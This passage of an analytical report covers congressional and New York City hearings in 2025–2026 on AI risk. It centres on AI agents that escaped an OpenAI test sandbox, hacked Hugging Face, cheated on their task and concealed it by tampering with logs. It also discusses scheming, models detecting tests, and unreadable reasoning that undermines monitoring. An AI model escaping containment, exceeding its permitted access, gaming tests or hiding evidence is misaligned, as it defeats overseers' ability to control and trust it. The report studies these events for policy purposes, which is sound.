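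Someone who forecasts extinction has no such record to offer, and small differences in confidence about each step of the argument greatly change the result. A person who gives each of the five steps an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier steps are true, ends with a 33 percent chance of catastrophe. At 60 percent a step, the result is 8 percent. Two sensible members could therefore hear the same testimony and reach very different estimates, with no document they could request to settle the disagreement. Still, even an 8 percent chance would be an appalling risk for a legislature to ignore.

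Clark's blackmail experiment falls between the two. It was a real event that other laboratories could repeat, though the executive was invented. It also supports one step in the forecaster's chain. In May 2023 no senator asked Altman how his worst fear might come about, but in June 2025 several members asked detailed questions about the experiment and what might follow from it. This suggests that members listen to warnings about loss of control when a witness presents evidence they can examine.

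Judgement of evidence can't be the whole explanation, because many of the same legislators readily accepted the case for speed. That case is also a forecast, in which rules slow American companies, China overtakes them, its lead lasts, and the Communist Party uses that lead to dominate other countries. The Commerce Committee heard from no one who had been harmed by a Chinese lead in AI, and the figures from Europe supported only the first of these steps. If members distrusted all long chains of inference, they would have pressed Cruz's witnesses as hard as Johnson pressed Clark.

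Good evidence of a present harm is also not enough by itself. The error rates Buolamwini reported had not led Congress to adopt a remedy. Children have a political advantage over the Uber drivers in her testimony, since nearly all voters care about children and neither party sees them as the other's cause. Members' sympathy for the parents was no doubt genuine, but it also carried little political risk.

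A senator can also support protecting children while promising to keep America ahead of China, because an age check on ChatGPT does not delay the training of OpenAI's next model. Moreno told Altman in a single sentence that he did not want to overregulate and that Congress could not repeat the mistakes of social media. A senator who wanted to license frontier models, or to hold one back until it had passed a test, would have had to choose between that and the race with China.

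## 2026: the Senate hearing on rogue AI agents

On 30 September 2026, five witnesses testified under oath before a Senate subcommittee that normally deals with disasters, the District of Columbia and the census. Its chairman, Josh Hawley, had titled the hearing "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by operating software itself, with little or no human direction. The witnesses could describe agents that had broken into a real company, whereas Jack Clark had relied on an experiment with a fictional executive when he told the House in June 2025 that models might turn against people.

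### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a sandbox meant to isolate them from outside systems. The agents escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models whose head, Clement Delangue, had testified to the House in 2023. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI said the models had been running with reduced safeguards and that an internal research prototype was mainly responsible. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the attackers between 9 and 13 July.

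According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for six days. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them.

Congress reacted quickly at first. By 23 July, House members had proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act", which would let federal authorities halt AI models, and six of them had drafted a bill requiring independent security audits of the most powerful ones (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026). The consumer group Public Citizen wanted Congress to investigate and to replace voluntary practices with enforceable standards. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, Branch (2026) argued on the group's behalf that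 the breach was a foreseeable failure of governance, because OpenAI had chosen the model, the test and which safeguards to leave out.

The summer recess followed. Irwin (2026) reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that legislators were occupied with other things on 4 September, when the public learned of another breakout, in which OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May and used it as a message board. OpenAI officials had reportedly known about it for weeks without disclosing it.

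### Alarm and suspicion in Congress

Four days later, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced that he had quit Anthropic after four months. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Two researchers still at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed that AI could cause human extinction. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, then called for urgent action.

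Coxon's statement, much like Helen Toner's testimony in 2024, was evidence of what the makers of AI systems believe, and it contained no new evidence about what those systems can do. Yet it seems to have stirred more members than the break-in did. Timing explains part of this, since the outside researchers published their findings only in late August, when much of Congress was away. A sentence about everybody dying is also much easier to repeat than a finding from 70,000 messages. The episode still counts against the idea that members respond mainly to evidence they can examine.

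Members of Congress disagreed about what to do. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas wanted to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bipartisan bill requiring a switch that lets people turn an AI system off. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress. House Speaker Mike Johnson, also a Republican, replied that if Congress held an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China" (The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*).

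Several Republicans distrusted the companies' motives, particularly after Amodei published an essay on 12 September urging AI developers to slow down, and Altman and Musk agreed with him. *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026) quotes Troy Downing of Montana, a former research scientist, who pointed out that any executive "crying gloom and doom" could stop his own company's work. Brad Knott of North Carolina suspected big businesses of using the government to suppress competition.

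Downing's point is weaker than it sounds, because asking for a rule that binds every company reveals little about an executive's motive. An executive who is honestly afraid would ask for one because a company that stops alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, but so would an executive who wanted to keep out smaller competitors. Coxon is harder to accuse of self-interest because he gave up his equity when he left.

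Neither party was united. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chairs the House AI task force, wanted Congress to act before "a Chernobyl moment". One senior Democrat on a committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make predictions so extreme usually damage their own credibility. The same lawmaker favoured the select committee on AI that Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona had proposed, because it would be "a waste" to have personal or committee staff learn the subject when another panel could do it for them. Other members disliked the idea because a new panel might take some of their committees' jurisdiction.

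In a letter to Altman on 9 September, Hawley announced an investigation of OpenAI and demanded documents by 1 October. He wrote that three Anthropic researchers had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent, according to Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*. He also accused OpenAI of continuing its tests after learning that its agents were misbehaving. The Blaze's *As AI panic spreads, Josh Hawley launches federal investigation* (2026) quotes the letter's closing questions about banks and utilities, personal data, and who is liable "when AI goes rogue". By the time of the hearing, he was still asking about liability but no longer cited the 10 percent figure.

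### What the witnesses had observed

*Rogue AI* (2026), the hearing announcement from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs, lists Chris Painter, president of METR; Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models; Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University; and Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems. The fifth and final panelist was Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

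Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call (*Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026) that the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members in recent weeks. As at the 2024 insiders' hearing, nobody on the panel spoke for the company under discussion. The panel also did not include a researcher known for doubting that AI could escape human control, so senators heard little challenge to the witnesses' interpretation of what had happened.

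Painter mostly reported facts. He opened *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) by saying that policymakers needed reliable information about "what we have actually observed from AI systems". He testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the July test. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. These figures come from *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). The agents had also found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to conceal it, partly by interfering with logs.

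About one agent in eight joined the board, and more than half of those joined the attack. The 700 participants did not decide independently, because they were reading one another's messages and a single agent's idea could spread to hundreds. The 7 percent who took part is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many of OpenAI's agents are inclined to hack strangers. The 8,800 agents that did not join the board may have behaved well, or they may never have come across it.

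Painter's figures have a good basis. The investigators had the messages from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including the models' written reasoning, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR said that, apart from the cases it flagged, the company had cut nothing important to the report's conclusions. The investigation did not cover earlier episodes during training or a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure.

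The numbers are therefore reliable for one incident but of little help in judging how often such incidents happen. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped a test environment or faked results (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). Nobody can turn that count into a rate without knowing how many tasks agents have completed properly. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's ranking member, worried that companies might never report many other incidents, and the German case justified his concern.

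Gaudette described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system pointed the attacker towards the network that controls the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had replaced its equipment's default passwords. Gaudette said AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry", not necessarily inventing new kinds of attack.

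His case raised a different problem from Painter's. In Monterrey, an AI system helped a person who wanted to do harm, whereas nobody at OpenAI had wanted the attack on Hugging Face. Better control of agents would do little to protect a water company from a human criminal. Gaudette said that many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their own networks, and he asked for better sharing of threat information and a clearer federal contact during an attack. These measures would be useful even if all of Coxon's claims were wrong.

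### What they inferred about deception

Hobbhahn testified about scheming, which *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) defines as models knowingly deceiving people to pursue their own goals while concealing their true capabilities and intentions. Investigators can observe that a log was altered, but they have to infer whether a model altered it knowingly and for what purpose. Painter made this kind of inference when he told the senators that the break-in was "just an offshoot of this much more ambitious goal that the agents had pursued".

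The inference is stronger than it would be for a person, because the investigators could read many of the agents' written reasoning. Kokotajlo told the senators that the agents knew the attack lay outside their assigned task and carried it out anyway. The breach supports part of the argument about loss of control, since it shows that training had not reliably produced the goals OpenAI intended, and that a capable system may hide what it is doing when being discovered would keep it from reaching its goal. It does not show what the agents would have done to resist a shutdown, which goes further than hiding cheating to get a better score.

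METR had come close to anticipating the breach. Before the attack on Hugging Face became public, it had studied models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, using tests and company information. It concluded in its Frontier Risk Report that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the Frontier Risk Report.

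Kokotajlo drew attention to an awkward detail. The agents had apparently gone through some training meant to make them do what people want, and had received reasonable-looking scores when OpenAI tested the result. If so, the tests did not predict how the agents would behave. In his five-minute statement, published as Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he gave three reasons to expect such tests to become less useful:

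- Models increasingly recognise when people are testing them, so good behaviour in a test says less about behaviour elsewhere.
- Researchers have been able to follow a model's reasoning by reading its "chain of thought", the text it writes while working through a problem, and that text is becoming less informative.
- Models are becoming better at hacking than people are, so they may succeed in covering their tracks.

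Gallego asked Hobbhahn how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered. A year earlier, researchers had studied an OpenAI model whose reasoning was partly not in English, and they could not fully understand it. Hobbhahn said one could train another model to translate, but called this "a very brittle solution". A person who cannot read the original has no direct way to check whether the translation is faithful.

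Good behaviour can never count as evidence against the claim that models will seem safe even when they are not, which makes the claim weaker. But researchers can test part of it by training a model to hide something and checking whether auditors who do not know the secret find it. Hobbhahn's first request was for a law requiring "embedded evaluations", which would make such work easier by giving independent researchers the same access as employees throughout a model's development. He also wanted monitoring during training and use, and a requirement to keep models' reasoning readable.

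Apollo would be well suited to some of that work and already offers a monitoring product called Watcher, so Hobbhahn had an interest in the outcome, but his proposal addresses a real gap. Kokotajlo compared METR's six days at OpenAI to being invited to Jurassic Park to investigate one worker's death, with no questions allowed about the other dinosaur escapes.

More broadly, Hobbhahn claimed that capabilities are outpacing alignment. As evidence, he wrote that Anthropic's Claude had made the code for training a small model run 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. He also cited Anthropic's estimate, produced with its own models, that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Both figures show rapid progress in capability, but neither measures alignment, so they don't show that alignment is falling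 behind. The breach is better evidence for his claim than the code speedup.

### Forecasts of automated research

Kokotajlo thought AI companies could automate all of AI research "any year now" and guessed a 50 percent chance by the end of 2028. Hobbhahn said companies could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years. Both forecasts extrapolate from what AI does now. Kokotajlo said AI already writes almost all the code at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the companies have begun training models to do the rest of the research. But research also requires deciding which experiments are worth running and what the results mean, and it is much harder to judge how soon a model will do this well.

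He expected automation to bring swarms of several hundred thousand agents, hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. People at the companies now act like managers of AI employees. After automation, he said, they would resemble a board of directors whose company consists entirely of AI systems, and would depend on those systems to explain what was going on. He quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. Painter said agents already work so fast and in such volume that companies often rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*).

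The 50 percent is Kokotajlo's forecast for the automation of research, but a listener could easily mistake it for the chance of catastrophe. In his spoken statement he called automation under present conditions "a recipe for disaster" but did not say how likely disaster was. Two senators could accept his forecast and still differ tenfold on the risk of losing control through automated research. If one thinks such research would have a one-in-five chance of ending in loss of control and the other thinks one in fifty, their overall estimates are 10 percent and 1 percent.

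His main remedy was to take computing power away from AI research. He said estimates suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of theirs for it, and he proposed a cap of something like 10 percent, with the rest going to customers and safety work. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power, uses 50 for research, and doubles its total supply every year. The cap would cut research to 10 units at first, but after about two years and four months the supply would have grown fivefold, and 10 percent would again be 50 units. The cap would therefore delay research that needs a given amount of computing power but not prevent it. The delay would matter a great deal to someone who expects automation by 2028, though the company might recover some of the lost time through more efficient methods.

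Kokotajlo also wanted the companies to disclose incident logs and the share of computing power they devote to safety, LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Kokotajlo and Coxon repeated their warnings to the New York City Council five days later, according to RTTNews' *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026).

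### China and voluntary pledges

The senators did not dispute that the breach was serious. Those who hesitated to regulate mostly cited China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted stronger safeguards but said that "if we pause, we're not going to see China pause". Gary Peters of Michigan, the senior Democrat on the full committee, felt caught "between a rock and a hard place". Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life".

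Gallego questioned the premise, asking why a government that tightly restricts the internet and social media would suddenly allow AI agents "to go crazy". His doubt is reasonable given how Beijing behaves, but it applies better to products that the Chinese public might use than to research laboratories and the armed forces, where a government might accept more danger in secret. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came out of an internal test, which rules on public products do not cover. No witness appeared as an expert on China, so the hearing did not test Ernst's prediction or Gallego's reply.

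The objection about China applied most strongly to the proposal to cut computing power for research, although LaCasse reports a suggestion that the cut would slow China's progress too. Ashley Moody, another Florida Republican, asked about incident reporting and transparency, which would take little time away from research. She also raised fraud and harm to children, so the hearing covered near-term harms as well as rogue agents.

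Democrats were more concerned about relying on companies' voluntary promises. The day before the hearing, the heads of several AI companies had gone to the White House and signed a voluntary commitment to internal controls and audits. President Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but Richard Blumenthal said a company could simply decide to stop being morally bound. Kim saw a growing understanding that Congress could not rely on such commitments, which might turn out to be "just empty declarations".

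Their objection is sound about enforcement, because nobody outside a company can compel it to keep up voluntary improvements, and the public can judge its conduct only by what it chooses to reveal. A company may well improve without a law, though. OpenAI had already announced changes to its testing and monitoring after the breach, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. Blumenthal urged support for the testing bill he and Hawley had introduced, under which the Department of Energy would run the tests. The bill covers loss of control, the use of AI by foreign adversaries, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition and the labour market, so a senator could support it out of concern for either catastrophic or near-term harm.

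### Hawley's turn to liability

Hawley said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity with extinction. According to MeriTalk, he wanted less talk about "the end of the world" and more about making companies answer for their products. He rejected an antitrust exemption that would let the companies cooperate, and he did not want them writing their own regulations. He considered an AI agent a product whose makers should pay for the damage if it crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank.

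He had favoured lawsuits since 2023 and now planned a bill that would make developers liable for designing agents recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly. It would also let prosecutors charge a company that knew its agents could commit crimes and failed to build reasonable safeguards.

Hawley's slogan, "if you break it, you pay for it", implies broader liability than his proposal would impose. Suppose an agent escapes from a test and disables a hospital's computers, at a cost of $20 million. Under strict liability, the hospital would have to prove that the agent caused the damage. Under negligence, it would also have to prove that the developer had failed to take reasonable care. Recklessness is harder still to prove, because the hospital would ordinarily have to show that the developer knew of a serious risk and disregarded it. Under Hawley's proposal alone, a developer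 that was merely careless would owe the hospital nothing.

Ohm went further than the chairman. He told the senators that victims might already have a case under state negligence and product-liability law, and that the Federal Trade Commission could act against unfair or deceptive practices. Criminal law was harder to apply, because hacking statutes often require proof of intent and Congress wrote them with human offenders in mind. He suggested letting people sue AI developers and users under the main federal law against hacking, and wanted strict liability where an agent causes death, serious injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Without new legislation, he expected years of "confusing case law".

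Some of that litigation had begun. On the eve of the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face breach. The group did not ask for damages, but sought a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious.

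### Whether liability avoids the forecast

Liability seems to let a committee avoid the argument about extinction. Senators do not have to decide how dangerous AI is, because each company has to decide for itself and pay if it is wrong. A developer that sees a 1 in 100 chance of its next model causing $40 billion in damage can expect to pay $400 million on average, so it has reason to spend up to that amount on removing the risk. A developer that puts the chance at 1 in 100,000 has reason to spend only $400,000. If the danger is imaginary, the law costs careful companies very little, and Downing and Coxon could both vote for it.

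This is an advantage for harms of moderate size. It also addresses the suspicion that executives talk of doom to avoid blame, because a chief executive who has publicly warned that his product may escape control will find it hard to tell a jury that he did not know of the risk.

However, the committee still relies on a forecast, which it has left to the developer. The developer may be too optimistic because it wants to release its model before a rival does. The second developer in the example might underestimate the risk by a factor of a thousand and sincerely see no reason to take more care. Victims would learn of the error only after the damage.

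Liability based on what a company knew can also discourage it from investigating incidents or disclosing them. A log that helps METR understand an incident may also help a plaintiff prove recklessness, so a cautious lawyer might advise against inviting METR to investigate. Painter had asked for more disclosure, and OpenAI had let the investigators in voluntarily. A liability law would therefore work better alongside a duty to report incidents and keep the records. Tracing an attack to its source would require the same records, and may become difficult if Kokotajlo is right that agents will learn to erase the evidence.

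Another difficulty, shown by the Hugging Face breach, is that courts base compensation on the damage done, and an incident may do modest damage while revealing a much larger danger. Hobbhahn called the recent incidents "our warning shots". If cleaning up after one costs its victims $3 million, a developer that pays them $3 million owes nothing more, even if the same fault in a stronger model could disable a power grid. A court order of the kind the California plaintiffs want could address the danger earlier, but a judge would then have to assess a future risk, the task Hawley hoped to avoid.

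Damages also deter too little once the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a developer worth $400 billion runs a 1 in 100 risk of causing $4 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $40 billion, but the developer can lose at most $400 billion, so its own expected loss is $4 billion. It has a financial reason to spend only a tenth of what the risk would justify on prevention, and a start-up with few assets has even less reason to spend. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap if an insurer were willing to cover such a sum.

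A developer would expect to pay nothing for causing extinction, because there would be no plaintiff and no court. The same could be true of a permanent loss of control, if people were still alive but could no longer enforce a judgment. The threat of a lawsuit might still help indirectly, because the steps a developer takes to avoid paying for hospital break-ins by its agents may also prevent something worse. But liability would give developers no direct financial reason to reduce the irreversible part of the risk. To prevent that part, a legislature has to restrict developers beforehand, and it cannot decide how strictly without some view of how likely the catastrophe is.

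## Outside the regular hearings in 2026: roundtables, shadow hearings and the New York City Council

Josh Hawley could call witnesses about rogue agents in September 2026 because he chaired a subcommittee. Most of the legislators who became alarmed about extinction that month were Democrats, but Republicans chaired the committees in both chambers. So Bernie Sanders in the Senate and Ro Khanna in the House invited experts to sessions that didn't need a chair's consent, and some of the year's starkest warnings came from those sessions. The New York City Council, which can issue its own subpoenas, questioned four AI companies under oath in October. Party control is only part of the explanation, since Republicans ran the earliest of these meetings.

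### Fears of destruction at a House roundtable

On 16 April a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" with AI executives, academics and people introducing AI at large companies. Roundtables are committee discussions that are less formal than hearings. The House's rules on questioning time and witness disclosures are for hearings, so people at a roundtable can talk more freely, but the public may learn less about the guests' interests.

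Members began with problems close to their own work. According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report reposted by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, the Virginia Democrat James Walkinshaw worried that federal employees were giving chatbots sensitive government data. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether the law should forbid AI pornography that uses a real person's likeness. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that a model might stop American forces from killing because it judged the action immoral, while Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, objected to how the administration was using AI in its war with Iran. McGuire's fear that a model would override its operators is a loss-of-control concern, though most people who raise that concern worry about AI causing harm rather than refusing to kill.

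Many members were also uneasy about Mythos, a model that Anthropic was releasing only to selected customers because of its apparent skill at hacking. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

Robert Atkinson, founder of ITIF, the think tank whose analyst had argued against doomsday language at Schumer's forum in 2023, said of AI, "I don't think it's going to kill us." But he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously, because people need to know much more about how the models work. Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, told members that constituents were looking to them, not to companies, for protection. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had no faith that Congress would act in time, and imagined that in ten years "the house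 is on fire". Eric Burlison, the Missouri Republican who opened the meeting, asked what congressional districts should do to attract AI firms.

This session had the widest range of views of any informal session that year, and members of both parties came. It didn't commit them to anything, so Crane could ask about destruction and Burlison about recruiting businesses without either having to explain how the two topics fit together.

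### Sanders's panel with Chinese researchers

Sanders, an independent from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, livestreamed a 75-minute panel from the Capitol on 29 April. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) names the speakers as Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT; David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal; Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance; and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance. Zeng and Xue joined by video.

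They could speak to a question that congressional committees had mostly answered by guessing. A defence strategist had told the House in 2025 that he suspected nobody in China was discussing these risks, and at Hawley's hearing senators argued about Beijing's intentions without an expert on China. Xue called the idea of a US-China race an "inaccurate narrative" and said the two countries had a common interest in safety research. His official position makes him worth hearing but also unlikely to criticise his government in front of an American senator. His appearance shows that senior people in China discuss the risks, but not that China would slow its laboratories down.

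Zeng thought present systems already pose catastrophic risks, because people overestimate how much these systems understand. His institute had identified 94 classes of threat to AI safety, and he said every one traced back to human behaviour recorded in training data. Margaret Mitchell had made a similar argument to the Senate in 2024. Both arguments are open to doubt, because a system might learn to deceive its supervisors without copying anyone.

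All four panelists agreed that Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, was not exaggerating when he put the odds of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. The panel included no skeptic like Atkinson to dispute the estimate. Sanders also cited polling in which 95 percent of Americans opposed an "uncontrolled" race to superintelligence, but most people would oppose anything described as an uncontrolled race. He complained that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat, which is unfair to Blumenthal, who held a hearing with Bengio and Russell in 2023.

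Tegmark linked the risk of extinction to a present harm. He had met Megan Garcia, whose son died after months of conversation with chatbots, and he said it made no sense to tolerate such products because of China. Legislators can cite competition to oppose both licensing frontier models and regulating chatbots, so people worried about either danger have cause to question that argument.

### Hinton behind closed doors

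On 16 September Sanders held a private briefing for members of both chambers. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, listed the speakers as Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, had announced the briefing as bipartisan. Sanders had invited both parties, but John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican who came, according to the Korean broadcaster SBS News' *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026).

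Because this was a briefing, nobody took an oath or kept a transcript, as HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. The public knows only what the participants chose to tell reporters. Hinton told them that the breach was a "little Chernobyl". NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), citing NBC, quotes him as saying that Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to create safeguards. He said this was because researchers who once expected superintelligence in 30 or 50 years now expected it in a few, and because AI had begun to design better AI.

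Those reasons support urgency, but they don't support a forecast of one year over one of three. When researchers shorten their forecasts together, they may all be responding to the same few results, or to each other. AI can also do much of the work of designing its successors while people still choose the direction. At a hearing, a senator could have asked Hinton how he arrived at a year, and anyone could have read his answer.

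A closed room can help members speak candidly, as Schumer had hoped with his forums. Schumer's guests disagreed with each other, but members at Sanders's meeting did not hear the case against banning superintelligence. A week later, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to impose such a ban and create a federal agency for advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

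### Khanna's shadow hearings

Khanna had become the ranking member of the House Select Committee on China. He had no power to call its hearings, so he turned to shadow hearings.

The committee's Democrats held at least two shadow hearings in the autumn of 2026, and probably three. *MEDIA ADVISORY* (Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026) announced one on human rights for 15 September, just before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. On 23 September, Khanna led a session on AI governance. Miriam Vogel, head of the nonprofit EqualAI, cited simulations in which ordinary uses of AI agents escalated into crises, and urged companies to govern AI from design through use. *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel* (Revell, 2026) calls this a House hearing, but a ranking member cannot chair one, so it was almost certainly a shadow hearing. The third took place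 on 3 December.

That day, Khanna recalled that at the Democrats' previous shadow hearing he had proposed five principles for an AI treaty with China: a global pause on recursive self-improvement, a global pause on AGI, mandatory kill switches, mandatory audits, and verification that Beijing was complying. The news agency IANS does not date the earlier hearing. It was probably the 23 September session, which dealt with AI and came just before Trump met Xi. Three days before that session, Khanna had called for a ban on self-improving AI and for verification on CBS's *Face the Nation*. A shadow hearing in October or November would also fit.

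In the CBS interview, Khanna also answered the objection that Chinese companies copy American models. He said this was a reason to regulate American models, since some of their safeguards would then protect the world. But a company that trains its model on another model's answers can leave out the refusals. Clark had told the same committee in 2025 that DeepSeek's models had the abilities of American ones without the protective measures.

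The witnesses on 3 December were Malo Bourgon of MIRI, who had used Schumer's forum to propose an international coalition against smarter-than-human AI; Ben Angel Chang, founding chief executive of the Center for American Continuity; and Janet Egan, who directs emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress. Committee Democrats had said members would ask them about automated cyberattacks, weaknesses in frontier models, the rapid progress of Chinese models, and AGI.

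Khanna said that if China won the AI race, its surveillance state would become the global norm, and if America won without rules, millions of people would lose their livelihoods. He admitted that a comprehensive treaty would not come soon with Trump in office, so he proposed three smaller steps: China should stop its companies from automating cyberattacks, both countries should restrict access to advanced AI models for biology, and both should stop AGI while they still could. A member who thinks loss of control is a fantasy could support the first two, because they concern people who misuse AI. The third repeats the most difficult demand of the comprehensive treaty, so it is not a smaller step.

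IANS quotes Khanna at length and none of the three experts. That is understandable for an agency covering an Indian American politician for Indian readers, but it also shows a weakness of the format. Reporters have little reason to follow a session that cannot produce a bill, except to record what a prominent member thinks. Park found that members make more speeches when they are in the minority, and a shadow hearing lets them do so without interruption from opponents.

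### New York questions the companies

The New York City Council met as a Committee of the Whole on 5 October, with all 51 members entitled to take part. Speaker Julie Menin had written to Altman and Amodei on 15 September, according to World Journal's *紐約市議會下月辦AI安全聽證 要求OpenAI、Anthropic代表出席*. Meta agreed to send someone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed only after the Council threatened to subpoena them, Menin said in Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI said it wanted to work with the city but refused to attend even after a subpoena, and the city went to court, CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* reported.

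The threat forced four companies to answer questions in public under oath, which Hawley's invitation to Altman five days earlier had not done. None sent its chief executive. OpenAI sent Morgan Dwyer, its head of policy development and operations; Google and Meta sent the policy officials Alice Friend and Shane Cahill; and Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who runs the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. All four witnesses appeared by video, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*.

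The former employees were blunter. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic had alarmed Congress in September, said it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs". He said that the companies fixed problems after they occurred, and that this approach worked for a photo-sharing app but not for the most powerful technology ever built. Daniel Kokotajlo asked for more transparency and a slowdown. When Menin asked how to weigh safety against competition with China, Alex Turner, who had researched alignment at Google DeepMind, answered that China was not the only possible adversary. "Misaligned AI is everyone's adversary," he said, referring to AI whose goals differ from those of the people it serves. He thought such AI might one day be more powerful than China.

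The oath mattered most for questions of fact. Dugan reports in the *Wall Street Journal* that Dwyer was asked about researchers whom OpenAI had fired for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. Dwyer had not been involved in the decision and did not know whether that was the reason, but said that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation. The answer may be true, but the Council learned very little from it. A company that chooses its own witness can send someone who does not know the answer. A subpoena for documents, or for the person who made the decision, would have been more useful.

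Menin also asked about a remark of Altman's, published the day before, that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits. Dwyer replied that some risks were clearly unacceptable, but that OpenAI wanted as many people as possible to benefit from AI. The two statements are consistent if "bad things" means ordinary harms and "unacceptable" risks are catastrophes. But on that reading, the company expects the public to put up with some near-term harm, and none of the reported answers addressed the possibility that the people who suffer it may not be those who benefit.

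### Ten bills and ten hours

In November 2025 the Council passed measures on how city agencies use AI. One was a bill of Menin's meant to ensure fairness, protect privacy and increase transparency, according to New York City Council (2025). Less than a year later the Council was considering ten bills aimed mostly at the companies. Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat* outlines the main ones.

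The broadest proposal would forbid anyone to market, sell or deploy certain AI models in the city unless an outside body had validated them and a human operator could shut them down. Validators would check performance, privacy, safety and disparate impact (worse results for one group than for another), so a single inspection would cover both discrimination and more dangerous faults. Companies could pay up to $25,000 for each violation. That would be trivial for a large developer if a city agency counted an unapproved model as one violation, but the total could reach $2.5 billion if the agency counted each of 100,000 users separately.

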